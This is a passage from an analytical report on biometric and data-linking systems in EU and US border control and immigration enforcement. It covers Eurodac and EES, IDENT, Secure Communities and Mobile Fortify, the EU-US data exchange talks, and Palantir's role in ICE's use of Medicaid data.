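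The reply works for the portal, which mostly saves officials from logging in several times, but it does not answer the objection to Article 20. That article lets police use data collected by border guards, visa offices and asylum authorities when they are not investigating a crime, which is a new purpose even if all the data already existed. But the purpose is written into the law, and legislators narrowed it after criticism, so Article 20 is a weak case of function creep in Koops's sense. National laws that choose wide purposes and loose conditions would be a stronger case, because fewer people outside the country concerned would notice them.

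Linking also benefits the people in the databases. A traveller who shares a name and date of birth with a wanted man can get a green link, so the next border guard can see that they are different people. Police can search the repository to identify the dead after a disaster, if national law allows. According to Euro Weekly News' *A major EU border system goes live today* (2026), European officials expect the system to reduce errors and help detect people with several identities. eu-LISA also lists lower costs and better internal security as benefits. The supervisor has not opposed every step. In its June 2025 comments on facial images in ECRIS-TCN, the EDPS (2025) welcomed a clearer statement of what the images are for and the attention to data quality.

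The Commission's evidence of success so far concerns border control. According to Commission figures reported by VisasNews, 32,000 people have been refused entry under the Entry/Exit System, including nearly 800 whom officials considered a threat to internal security and almost 7,000 who had overstayed. Some of them would also have been refused under the old checks, which already used alerts and stamps. The figures show what a central record of entries can do, but not whether linking that record to asylum and police files adds anything.

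### What is running in late 2026

The matching service came first, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/875* (2025) set its start for 19 May 2025. The Entry/Exit System followed in October 2025. All Schengen countries, the European states that have abolished checks at their common borders, had deployed it by 10 April 2026, according to eu-LISA's *News and events*. The search portal and the identity repository began operating on 12 June 2026, the day the new Eurodac law took effect. eu-LISA expects the full framework, including the multiple-identity detector, by 2027.

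Border posts have struggled to keep up with the Entry/Exit System (EES). Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities were switching the system off when passenger numbers overwhelmed it, and collecting no biometrics in the meantime. Liang (2026) reported in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* that by September Brussels had informally allowed nine countries to put off full biometric checks indefinitely, after insisting that there would be no extension. The nine include France, Germany and Italy (Deccan Chronicle, *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks*, 2026). In October airlines and airports asked for six changes, including wider registration before travel (Liang, *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*, 2026).

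These gaps affect police checks on the street as well as checks at the airport. If the guard did not take Ana's fingerprints, a fingerprint search a few weeks later finds nothing, and Article 20 then requires the police to search by name and passport details, which are easier to get wrong or lie about.

ETIAS has no start date. Which? reported in *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* that the Commission had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026, at €20 an application, and make it compulsory in early 2027. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the launch had been postponed indefinitely. There was still no date in October, when Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) attributed the delay to the Entry/Exit System. More than 150 fraudulent websites were already targeting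 travellers, although the official portal had not opened.

The Schengen Information System is not fully connected either. According to its *Outlook 2026*, eu-LISA aims this year to finish designing the system's connection to the shared parts and to begin developing it. So the single search across six databases is set out in law but not yet fully working. Police and border guards who use the portal in December 2026 find no ETIAS records because none exist.

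Delays have been common from the start. Biometric Update's *EU target for interoperable police border biometrics databases delayed until 2027* reported on a document, shared by Statewatch, that set out the timetable interior ministers agreed in 2023. The Entry/Exit System was to be ready in autumn 2024, ETIAS in May 2025 and the detector by the end of 2026. The Entry/Exit System arrived a year late, and ETIAS has not arrived.

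According to Biometric Update's *EU-Lisa positive about EES despite three countries lagging behind deployment* (2026), the French biometric systems maker Idemia Public Security and the French IT services group Sopra Steria built the matching service, having won the contract five years earlier. The service had a budget of about €300 million, and eu-LISA has set aside more than €168 million for the interoperability components from 2026 to 2028.

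These companies supply one engine for border control, visas, asylum and police work, but the limits on its use come from the regulation, the Commission's implementing acts and eu-LISA's user profiles. The regulation also requires eu-LISA to keep outside contractors' staff away from the personal data. Contractors therefore cannot notice misuse, and they have no duty under the regulation to look for it. If the police search the repository unlawfully, the police agency's own auditors, eu-LISA and the data protection authorities can find out.

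### The AI Act's later deadline

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats software that identifies people in migration and border control as high-risk, with a few exceptions such as checking travel documents. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The EU gave its own databases more time. Annex X lists the laws behind all six databases, along with the two interoperability regulations. Under Article 111, AI systems that are part of these databases and went into service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply.

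The matching service began in May 2025, so it can run for more than five and a half years before the high-risk duties apply to it. The Act's outright bans apply regardless, and evaluations of the databases must take its requirements into account in the meantime. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for other systems too, until December 2027 at the latest for border control, but kept the 2030 date for the EU databases.

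Some of the most sensitive additions could miss the August 2027 cut-off. Eurodac may not get facial recognition until 2028, and for the Schengen Information System, eu-LISA planned only to draw up a facial recognition roadmap in 2026. If the new face matching counts as a separate AI system, it will have to meet the Act's requirements from the day it starts. If it counts as an upgrade of the matching service, eu-LISA can argue that it has until the end of 2030 to comply, and until then the service would process asylum seekers' faces, including those of six-year-olds, under the older rules.

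## US border biometrics: from fingerprint matching to face scans in the street

The United States linked its border, police and military biometrics before the EU did. Congress ordered the links in general terms, and the agencies worked out the details among themselves. The central system is IDENT, the Automated Biometric Identification System of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It was first used to recognise people who crossed from Mexico more than once and now covers more than 300 million people, most of them foreigners who entered the country lawfully or applied to enter.

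### From two fingers to ten

The Immigration and Naturalization Service introduced IDENT in 1994, starting near San Diego. Border Patrol agents there kept catching the same people, who gave a new name each time and were usually sent back to Mexico within hours. With IDENT, an agent took a photograph and the prints of both index fingers, and the software compared the prints with earlier ones. The service could then pick out frequent crossers and smugglers for prosecution.

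The FBI kept its own fingerprint system for criminal records, based on all ten fingers, and neither it nor IDENT could search the other. In June 1999 agents in New Mexico caught Rafael Resendez-Ramirez, whom the FBI and Texas police wanted for murder. IDENT showed his earlier crossings but no warrant, and the agents let him return to Mexico. Within days he returned to the United States, where he killed four more people. The separate databases were only part of the cause, because immigration staff who knew police were looking for him had never put an alert in IDENT.

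After that case and the attacks of September 2001, Congress pressed the agencies to connect their systems. DHS took over IDENT when the department opened in 2003, and in January 2004 it began fingerprinting visitors at airports, most of whom had broken no rule. A limited exchange with the FBI started in 2006. In late 2007, DHS began switching from two fingerprints to ten, which made the prints easier to compare with the FBI's. By 2008, police could have one set of prints searched in both systems.

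The Defense Department started its own biometric database in 2004. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan added prints from detainees and bomb fragments, but also from local people who wanted to work on American bases. In 2011, DHS and the Defense Department signed an agreement to exchange biometrics, so that DHS could check visa and refugee applicants against the military's records and the military could check people it met abroad against IDENT.

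The case for this exchange is strong. In 2009 the United States admitted Waad Ramadan Alwan, an Iraqi refugee who settled in Kentucky. The military already had part of a 2005 roadside bomb with his fingerprints on it, but nobody matched them to him until the FBI investigated him. He later pleaded guilty to terrorism charges. But the exchange also covers an Afghan who gave his fingerprints to get a cleaning job, and the Privacy Act does not protect him.

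### Secure Communities: from the jail to the immigration officer

Secure Communities used the FBI link to find people for deportation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, ran the programme. It began in October 2008 in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston.

1. A jail officer scans his ten fingerprints, as after any arrest, and the state's identification bureau sends them to the FBI for a criminal-record check.
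2. The FBI's system searches its own files and automatically forwards the prints to IDENT.
3. If IDENT finds a match, perhaps from an old visa application or an arrest at the border, the system alerts an ICE centre in Vermont.
4. Staff there look him up in immigration files, judge whether he seems deportable, and send their answer to the nearest ICE field office.
5. The field office decides whether to issue a detainer, which asks the jail to hold him for up to 48 hours after it would otherwise release him.
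6. If the jail agrees, ICE collects him and starts deportation proceedings or carries out an earlier deportation order.

The jail does nothing new until the fifth step, so the programme could spread quickly. It reached every county by January 2013. The search follows an arrest, so ICE also learns of people whom prosecutors never charge. The search misses many people who crossed the border unseen, because IDENT has no record of them.

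In 2011 the governors of Illinois, New York and Massachusetts tried to withdraw from Secure Communities, the program that checked arrested people's fingerprints against immigration records. ICE had signed agreements with the states, which made participation look optional. That August it cancelled them all, saying they were unnecessary because the FBI could pass prints to DHS without a state's consent. To leave, a state would have had to stop sending fingerprints to the FBI, and so give up criminal-record checks on the people it arrested.

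Counties had more power at the fifth step. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that detainers are requests that jails may decline, and a federal judge found that an Oregon county had violated the constitution by holding a woman on one. Many counties then stopped honouring detainers. In November 2014 President Obama replaced Secure Communities with a programme that had narrower priorities. President Trump restored it in 2017, and President Biden revoked Trump's order in 2021. The FBI kept forwarding the fingerprints throughout.

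### Who the programme removed, and whether crime fell

*The Labor Market Effects of Immigration Enforcement*, by Chloe East and colleagues (2023), attributes more than 454,000 deportations to Secure Communities. Up to 2014, ICE counted about 363,400 removals under the programme that involved people with criminal convictions. If the two figures cover the same removals, about a fifth of them involved people with no conviction.

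The share of deportees who had committed serious crimes depends on how "serious" is defined. Campaign groups that sued ICE for its records reported in 2010 that 79% of those deported either had no conviction or had come to ICE's attention over lower-level offences. That figure overstates the share without serious offences, because ICE's middle category at the time included burglary and fraud. By ICE's own count, more than a quarter of those deported in those early years had no conviction, although the agency had presented the programme as a way to find dangerous criminals.

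Because counties joined at different times, researchers could compare crime in those that had joined with crime in those that had not yet done so. Thomas Miles and Adam Cox did this in *Does Immigration Enforcement Reduce Crime?* (2014) and found no meaningful fall in the overall rate of serious crime or in homicide, rape, robbery or aggravated assault. Elina Treyger and colleagues, also in 2014, found no effect on crime and no sign that police had begun arresting more people from minorities to have them checked, as some critics had feared.

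These studies used crimes recorded by the police, which miss anything that victims do not report. *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety* (2024), by Felipe Gonçalves, Elisa Jácome and Emily Weisburst, used a national survey that also counts unreported crimes. It found that after the programme started, Hispanic victims were 30% less likely to report a crime and Hispanic people were 16% more likely to become victims. Police figures stayed flat because the fall in reporting offset the rise in crime. On this evidence the programme made Hispanic residents less safe, including citizens whom ICE had no power to deport.

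### Mobile Fortify: a border system in an agent's phone

Secure Communities searched IDENT only after an arrest. With the phone app Mobile Fortify, an immigration agent can run a search on someone in the street. The agent points the camera at the person's face or photographs their fingers, and the app can return a name, date of birth, nationality and any deportation order. The public learned of the app in June 2025, when the news site 404 Media published leaked emails. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, deportation officers were told in one email to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

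The technology belongs to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that runs the border. According to the ICE entry in DHS's inventory of its AI uses, reproduced on the website DHS AI Explorer, the app went live on 20 May 2025 and relies on two CBP systems, TVSI and ATS-C. The initials appear to refer to the Traveler Verification Service, which matches faces at airports and land crossings, and the Automated Targeting System, which screens travellers for risk. The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology to CBP, and ICE has no contract with NEC. According to the entry, ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, and the app only displays CBP's results. Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry-exit* (2025) reports that CBP's face matching also connects to IDENT.

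A face search is easier at an airport than in the street. Before a flight, the service collects photographs of the listed passengers. Each traveller then faces a fixed camera in good light, and the service compares them with those few hundred people. An agent in the street may not know who the person is, so the search has to cover a far larger collection. A 404 Media report cited by privacy groups put it at 200 million images.

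Suppose, for illustration, that face-matching software wrongly matches two strangers once in ten million comparisons. Comparing each traveller with the 300 passengers on a flight, it would produce a false match for about one traveller in 33,000. Searching 200 million images, it would produce about 20 false matches for every person scanned. A higher threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but makes the software miss more people who are in the collection. Any face matcher has this problem. CBP's own tests at the border found that the system failed to recognise up to 3% of travellers it should have matched, Biometric Update reported.

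Mobile Fortify fits Koops's definition of function creep better than anything in the Eurodac laws. CBP built the matching service to check travellers at the border. DHS then used it on pedestrians without a vote or an announcement, so nobody outside the government could object until someone leaked the emails.

### Privacy papers and the AI inventory

DHS staff must fill in a short form, a Privacy Threshold Analysis, to find out whether a new system needs a full privacy impact assessment. In a November letter, EPIC (2025) and other groups pointed out that the February 2025 form for Mobile Fortify showed that the app needed one, but that privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". ICE never wrote a privacy impact assessment for the app. One of the existing assessments the officers relied on covers the Enforcement Integrated Database, a store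 of arrest and deportation records.

DHS policy on mobile apps treats the short form as an initial screening, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*. An app that collects biometrics and location data should normally lead to a full assessment, a public notice and a notice to the person when the data is collected. According to the form, Mobile Fortify collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

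DHS keeps the app's images for 15 years, including those of American citizens, according to a lawsuit by the state of Illinois described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. At an airport, CBP normally deletes a citizen's photograph within 12 hours. The rule for photographing foreigners when they enter and leave the country, set out in the Federal Register's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), went through public notice and comment. The app did not, so citizens have stronger protection at the airport than in the street.

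The White House budget office requires agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains the term as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. DHS gave that label to 35 of its law enforcement uses in 2025, and its AI inventory applies it to both CBP's and ICE's entries for Mobile Fortify. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that ICE was using the app on people while still working on its AI impact assessment and had yet to identify the app's potential impacts. Agencies had until April to complete the minimum precautions or stop using such tools, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

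The inventory entry reproduced by DHS AI Explorer still lists both pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as "in progress". ICE did not appear to be winding the app down after the deadline. In June 2026, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* reported that the agency planned to give its face recognition technology to thousands of local police officers. Local officers could then get an answer from the federal government during a stop, whereas under Secure Communities they sent it fingerprints after an arrest.

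The inventory depends on what agencies choose to enter. FedScoop later reported that another high-impact tool, used in immigration interviews, had been running for a year before it appeared in the public inventory. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* criticized DHS for describing simple office tools fully but splitting its enforcement systems across several entries, so readers cannot see how the parts work together.

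### Scans, errors and lawsuits

Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to the Illinois complaint. DHS has not published a count of wrong matches, so the known errors are those that reached a courtroom or the press. In the best-documented error, described in court testimony that 404 Media reported in January 2026, an agent in Oregon photographed a woman in custody twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. One case is weak evidence of the error rate, but it shows that the app can return a name when it should return none.

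The consequences of an error depend on how much weight agents give the result. A 2023 DHS directive required the department to test face recognition for bias and barred it from being the sole basis for enforcement action. Illinois says DHS has since weakened such safeguards. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE had told his staff it treats a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. If agents follow that approach, a falsely matched citizen would have to disprove the result without the usual evidence.

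Errors may also be more common for some racial groups. The US standards institute NIST found in 2019 that many face-matching programs produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces, although some of the most accurate, including one from NEC, showed little difference. NIST tested on images such as police and visa photographs, and the photos agents take during street stops are usually worse. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, describe the app as integral to an operation in Minnesota early in 2026, in which the city of Minneapolis estimates that agents made 4,000 arrests.

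DHS defends the app as a lawful tool for verifying identity and immigration status. In early 2026 it told the press that the app uses a high matching threshold, searches only limited CBP immigration data and does not scrape social media. It also pointed out that no court had blocked the app. Immigration law lets officers without a warrant question a person they believe to be a foreigner about their right to be in the country. The privacy form does not settle whether that power extends to taking a face image from someone who has not agreed and keeping it for 15 years.

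Illinois and the city of Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operation in the city, and the face scans are one of several practices they challenge. According to Mustafa (2026), *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, the government planned to seek dismissal by 16 March, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and the complaint stated no valid claim. It also wanted to postpone the exchange of evidence until the judge had ruled on dismissal. The case was still open at that point, and the court had not decided whether the scans are legal.

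The jurisdiction argument matters because the Supreme Court does not let a state sue the federal government only on behalf of its residents. If Illinois loses on that ground, a ruling on the app's legality will depend on suits by people whom agents scanned, many of whom will never learn what happened to their image. People who observed immigration operations in Maine have brought their own suit. Kimery (2026) reported in October, in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, that court records in that case show ICE's data on the subjects of its investigations can feed CBP's screening at the border. The data can therefore move in both directions. Border photographs help ICE identify people in the street, and an encounter with ICE can affect how border officers treat someone returning from holiday.

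### The American request for European records

DHS also wants to search the biometric records of other governments. In February 2022 it told every country in the Visa Waiver Program, which allows visits to the United States of up to 90 days without a visa, to sign an Enhanced Border Security Partnership. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2025), the aim is to give DHS access to national biometric records for immigration screening and vetting. The agreements are due to be working by 31 December 2026, and DHS will then assess whether each country still meets the programme's requirements.

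In return, DHS offered access to its own collection, which Statewatch (2022) put at 1.1 billion "encounters", a count of the times officials recorded someone's biometrics, not of separate people. DHS approached EU governments individually rather than through the European Commission, which objected. By that summer, the United Kingdom and three unnamed EU countries had signed up, according to Biometric Update's *US signs deal to receive UK police biometrics*. Fichter (2026) reported in *USA soll Zugriff auf EU-Polizeidatenbanken erhalten* that Switzerland, which is outside the EU but in the visa programme, faces the same demand.

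The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2025) proposed a framework agreement with common rules for the whole EU, under which each member state would sign its own deal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported common safeguards, but warned that this would be the first EU agreement to give a non-EU country large-scale access to personal data, including biometrics, for border control. Its opinion, reported in eucrim's *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes*, called for any sharing to be strictly necessary and proportionate. In its press statement, the EDPS (2025) accepted border security as a legitimate aim but stressed how serious the interference with fundamental rights would be. The Council authorised the talks on 16 December 2025, in a decision published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

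DHS would query a member state's database when screening a traveller or an asylum seeker, according to Biometric Update's *US, EU move toward landmark biometric data sharing deal*. Suppose a German student applies to visit New York. If German police have her fingerprints on file because they detained her at a demonstration, a query could reveal that file even if she was never convicted.

The first draft of the EU-US data exchange proposal leaked in the spring of 2026, and Statewatch's *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws* argued that it broke EU law. A second draft from June narrowed the purpose from any "genuine risk" to a "serious and genuine risk to public security and public order", and required a yearly review of stored data. It also referred to "national information systems", apparently to exclude the EU's shared databases, such as Eurodac. Statewatch's *Latest EU-US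 data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026) considered the changes minor, because "public order" could still cover a peaceful protest.

American negotiators opposed further limits. They rejected a ban on transferring sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, because other information might reveal it indirectly. A total ban would indeed be hard to apply, since a photograph alone can suggest a person's ethnicity. But that difficulty is a reason to restrict how officials use photographs, and the American position would restrict officials less.

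On 10 September 2026 the Commission proposed that the EU sign the agreement. Cuomo (2026), in *EU–US*, reports that the text applies purpose limitation and requires independent oversight and remedies in court for people whose data the authorities mishandle. European governments would still depend largely on DHS to enforce those limits inside its own systems, and its privacy officers decided that existing paperwork was enough for Mobile Fortify. The European side could stop a breach by suspending the exchanges, which the draft published by Statewatch (2026) allows in certain circumstances, but a government that did so could put its citizens' visa-free travel at risk.

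The European Parliament's *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026), a briefing of 28 September, noted that the Parliament and the Council still had to approve the agreement. Member states can conclude their own deals under the agreement only once it is in force, so three months remained for the votes and more than twenty sets of bilateral talks before the American deadline.

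## Palantir: one software supplier for army, immigration service and police

Palantir Technologies is an American company whose software connects records that an organisation already holds in separate systems. Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and others founded it in 2003 with some early money from the CIA's venture capital arm, according to *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by the Quaker campaign group AFSC. The company now sells to an army, an immigration service, police forces and a health service. Governments built Eurodac and IDENT for one purpose each and later widened it, whereas customers decide from the start what Palantir's products are used for. Any limit on that use therefore has to come from the customer, the contract or the law.

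### What the software does

Palantir's two best-known products are Gotham, for intelligence analysts and police, and Foundry, for companies and civilian agencies. Both organise data in much the same way. Suppose a police force keeps burglary reports, a vehicle register and a log of prison visits in three systems, each with its own search screen.

1. The software copies the records from all three and refreshes them regularly.
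2. Engineers write rules that define what each column describes. "Keeper" in the vehicle register and "visitor" in the prison log both become a person, and an address becomes a place. Palantir calls the resulting catalogue of people, places, things and events, and the links between them, an ontology.
3. The software works out which records describe the same person. M. Keller, a prison visitor born in 1985, and Martin Keller, who keeps a grey van in Linden Street, become one entry.
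4. A detective opens Keller's entry and sees his van, his address and the prisoner he visits. She can also ask for everyone who keeps a grey van, lives within two kilometres of the burglaries and has visited a convicted burglar, and see the results on a map or in ranked order.

Without the software, the detective could have got the same list by searching three systems and comparing the results by hand, but she probably would not have tried unless she already had a suspect. The prison kept its log to control visits, and police now use it to help find suspects. A mistake at the third step is also hard to spot later. If the software treats two men named Martin Keller as one person, the detective sees one man with the other's prison visits.

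Administrators can restrict what each user sees and log each search, but the customer decides how strict these controls are. Customers can also run general-purpose models, such as the Anthropic models that Palantir began supplying to US defence agencies in 2024, on the connected records.

### The customers and the contracts

| Customer | What it bought | Date | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Case management, later ImmigrationOS and support for both | 2022 | Nearly $160 million potential value |
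| NHS England | A platform linking hospital data, from a group of companies led by Palantir | November 2023 | Up to £330 million over seven years |
| Police in Baden-Württemberg, Germany | Data analysis across police files | March 2025 | About €25 million over five years |
| US Army | One agreement replacing 75 contracts | Summer 2025 | Up to $10 billion over ten years |
| US Citizenship and Immigration Services | Undisclosed | Reported December 2025 | Under $100,000 |

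The Army figure is a ceiling, so actual spending may be lower. Police in the German state of Hesse have used Palantir's Gotham software since 2017.

Palantir's work for ICE spread from one part of the agency to another. When Amnesty International wrote to the company about its immigration work, Palantir (2020) replied that its only ICE contracts were with the criminal investigators. It made the same argument in a response to a human rights monitor, pointing out that ICE has several divisions and that it worked with just one. A different division, Enforcement and Removal Operations, arrests and deports people.

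By April 2025 the distinction no longer held. ICE's contract notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), records an award on 11 April for a new system, ImmigrationOS. ICE justified the award by saying that its deportation division "urgently requires" the system, and bought it by modifying its existing case-management contract. Bove (2026), in *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data*, put the award's value at $30 million through 2027.

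The contract modifications show how quickly the deportation work grew. According to figures in Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*, ICE committed about $41 million under the contract between January 2023 and March 2025, and about $81 million in the following six months.

ICE bought Palantir's software for criminal investigations and then found it easiest to buy deportation tools from the same company. In its justification for an earlier contract, ICE (2019) wrote that four other vendors had responded but none could maintain its system, because they had no access to Gotham's source code. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* reports that ICE again named Palantir as the only possible source when it renewed its ImmigrationOS support in September 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir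 for new surveillance backbone* reports that the agency planned to buy its next case-management system the same way.

Palantir told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, that it does not work with Customs and Border Protection but could in the future. ICE's Mobile Fortify app uses the border agency's face-matching service.

### From a hospital form to ICE

Medicaid is the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The states run it, partly with federal money, and the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) collects data on everyone enrolled. Immigrants without legal status cannot get ordinary coverage, but hospitals can bill Medicaid for treating them in an emergency, which puts their addresses in Medicaid's files.

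ICE had a policy from at least 2013 of not using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and CMS told patients on its website that it used personal information only to run its health programmes. Both were agency policies, so the agencies could withdraw them without asking Congress.

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos". It instructed agency heads to give officials they designated full access to unclassified records, allow agencies to combine them, and withdraw internal guidance that stood in the way. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud. That is a fair reason to compare databases, since duplicate benefit claims may show up only when records are compared. The order did not give deportation as a reason, and it applied only as far as existing law allowed.

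CMS began sending Medicaid data to ICE in June 2025. The two agencies signed a formal agreement on 9 July, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Bove reports that the agreement covered nearly 80 million patients. Twenty states, led by California, had sued by then or joined the case soon afterwards.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California first ruled on 12 August 2025, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. He found that CMS appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to information about every Medicaid patient, including citizens. He barred the use of data from the states that had sued, because the agencies had dropped a long-standing promise without weighing the consequences, a change he called a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal". But he did not consider it categorically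 unlawful for immigration officers to get data from a health agency, so the agencies could try again with better reasons.

On 29 December the judge allowed part of the plan. His second ruling, an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California with the same title, rests on a statute that requires federal agencies to give immigration authorities any record of the "identity and location of aliens" on request. Congress passed that law in 1952, thirteen years before it created Medicaid. The Privacy Act did not help the states, because it has an exception for law enforcement. CMS could therefore share the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully.

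Everything else was off limits, including medical records and citizens' data. If CMS could not separate the permitted data from the rest, it could not share any of it. Separating the data proved hard. Bove quotes the health policy research group KFF, which found that the Medicaid data available to researchers did not let them isolate immigrants without legal status. According to the government's own account in the Attorney General of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), CMS had sent ICE the data of people its database listed as non-citizens. That group includes refugees, students on visas and green card holders.

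The largest transfer came on 7 January 2026, nine days after the ruling. Joffe-Block reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) that the file covered millions of people, many of them in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included citizens.

The states spent two months asking what data ICE had received. On 20 February a government lawyer answered that ICE was still trying to "wrap its arms around" the unclear cases and had not loaded the data into any system its officers used. The government gave much the same answer on 13 March. In late March, as the states prepared to go back to court, it offered to delete the data it had received since the December ruling.

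In April Chhabria warned that the government could not use the data if it could not be careful with it, and in late May he paused the sharing. In July the Justice Department admitted that CMS had accidentally sent the January file to ICE again while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the file, searched more widely the next day and found that half a dozen users still had copies. An ICE official told the court that he knew of no other copies but that ICE could not be sure it had found every version.

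The same court filings revealed that ICE had sent the file to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. The government's evidence of deletion was that someone had removed the file from the chat. A redacted transcript appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete it. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset "pursuant to government instruction". Techdirt's *ICE Illegally Scooped Up Medicaid Data, Then Shared It With Palantir* (2026), which reproduces the statement, doubts that deleting the source file would remove the data from every place it had reached. No evidence has emerged that Palantir kept anything, but the states found out that the company had the file only because they were suing.

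On 3 September 2026 Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas (Becker's, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). He was sceptical about sharing the data of people with other temporary protections, and told the two sides to agree on a boundary. His orders protect only data from the 22 states now suing, so patients in the other 28 depend on the agencies' own rules. The full scope of the sharing is still unclear. In April the National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, complained in its own lawsuit that the agencies had never disclosed that scope. In a separate case, a federal judge in New York refused to block a health department plan to share aid recipients' data with DHS and other agencies, finding that the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients'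 Info*).

Tax records had stronger legal protection. Federal law makes them confidential, with an exception for criminal investigators who ask about a person whose name and address they already have. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to use that exception for ICE, which mainly wanted addresses it did not have. ICE requested addresses for 1.28 million people and received roughly 47,000. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington halted the arrangement because it was probably illegal. In February 2026 an appeals court hearing a separate case declined to block the arrangement.

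### ELITE and the value of an address

ICE wanted addresses because it had a tool that depends on them. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed that Palantir was working on an app for ICE, called Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), that maps possible deportation targets. According to Biometric Update, an officer can select one person or draw a boundary around a neighbourhood, and each entry opens a file with a name, photograph, date of birth and immigration number. The app also scores from 0 to 100 how likely the person is to be at the address.

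ICE cannot tell from the score whether it may arrest the person. Suppose 50 people on one housing estate each have a score of 60. If the scores are accurate, about 30 of them live there, and officers waiting in the car park will also meet the other residents. More addresses, which Medicaid could provide, raise the scores and put more people on the map but do not clarify anyone's immigration status.

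In an Oregon court case, one officer described the app as a map, "kind of like Google Maps", that marks people with an "immigration nexus". Testimony established that the term could cover any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, even by someone who had since become a citizen. Officers also testified that the app's leads were generally "not accurate". In February 2026 the judge found that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without warrants and had been "casting dragnets" over towns where farm workers lived, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

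DHS describes a more modest tool in its AI inventory. The entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE), lists Palantir as the vendor and 7 June 2025 as the start date. According to the entry, commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers check the results before acting. DHS therefore decided that ELITE is not "high-impact", the label it gave to Mobile Fortify. That reasoning fits the language models, which only extract addresses, but the Oregon officers were acting on the whole app.

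It is still disputed whether Medicaid addresses reached ELITE's map. The ELITE user guide, published in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, lists the health department, the parent of CMS, as a source of addresses. The government's lawyers told the states in February and March that the Medicaid data was not in ICE's enforcement databases. Both could be true if ELITE used other health department records, or Medicaid data that ICE received before the first injunction. The court filings show that the January file went from CMS to ICE and then to Palantir, but they do not show that it reached ELITE.

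### Testing the company's answer

Palantir tells its critics that it owns none of this data. *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a 2020 post in which the company calls itself "a data processor, not a data controller". The terms come from European law, where a controller decides why and how to use personal data and a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. Palantir's privacy statement makes the same distinction. According to The Intercept (2025), Karp, the chief executive, also rejected a New York Times report that the company might help compile a master list of personal information on Americans.

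The evidence fits the narrow claim that no pool of data exists across customers. EFF, one of Palantir's most persistent critics, says it never accused the company of building a single central database. CMS sent ICE the patient records, and nothing in the Medicaid filings suggests that ICE found them by searching another Palantir customer's system. Customer separation should stop an Army analyst from opening an English patient's file and stop Palantir from merging Army and patient data for its own use. Palantir would also risk losing most of its customers if it broke its promise to keep their data separate.

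However, the other half of the answer, that customers control their own data, does not reassure a Medicaid patient. ICE, the customer here, obtained data that a court had forbidden it to have and passed it to its supplier. Keeping each agency's account separate does not protect people once one agency has handed over their files at another's order or request.

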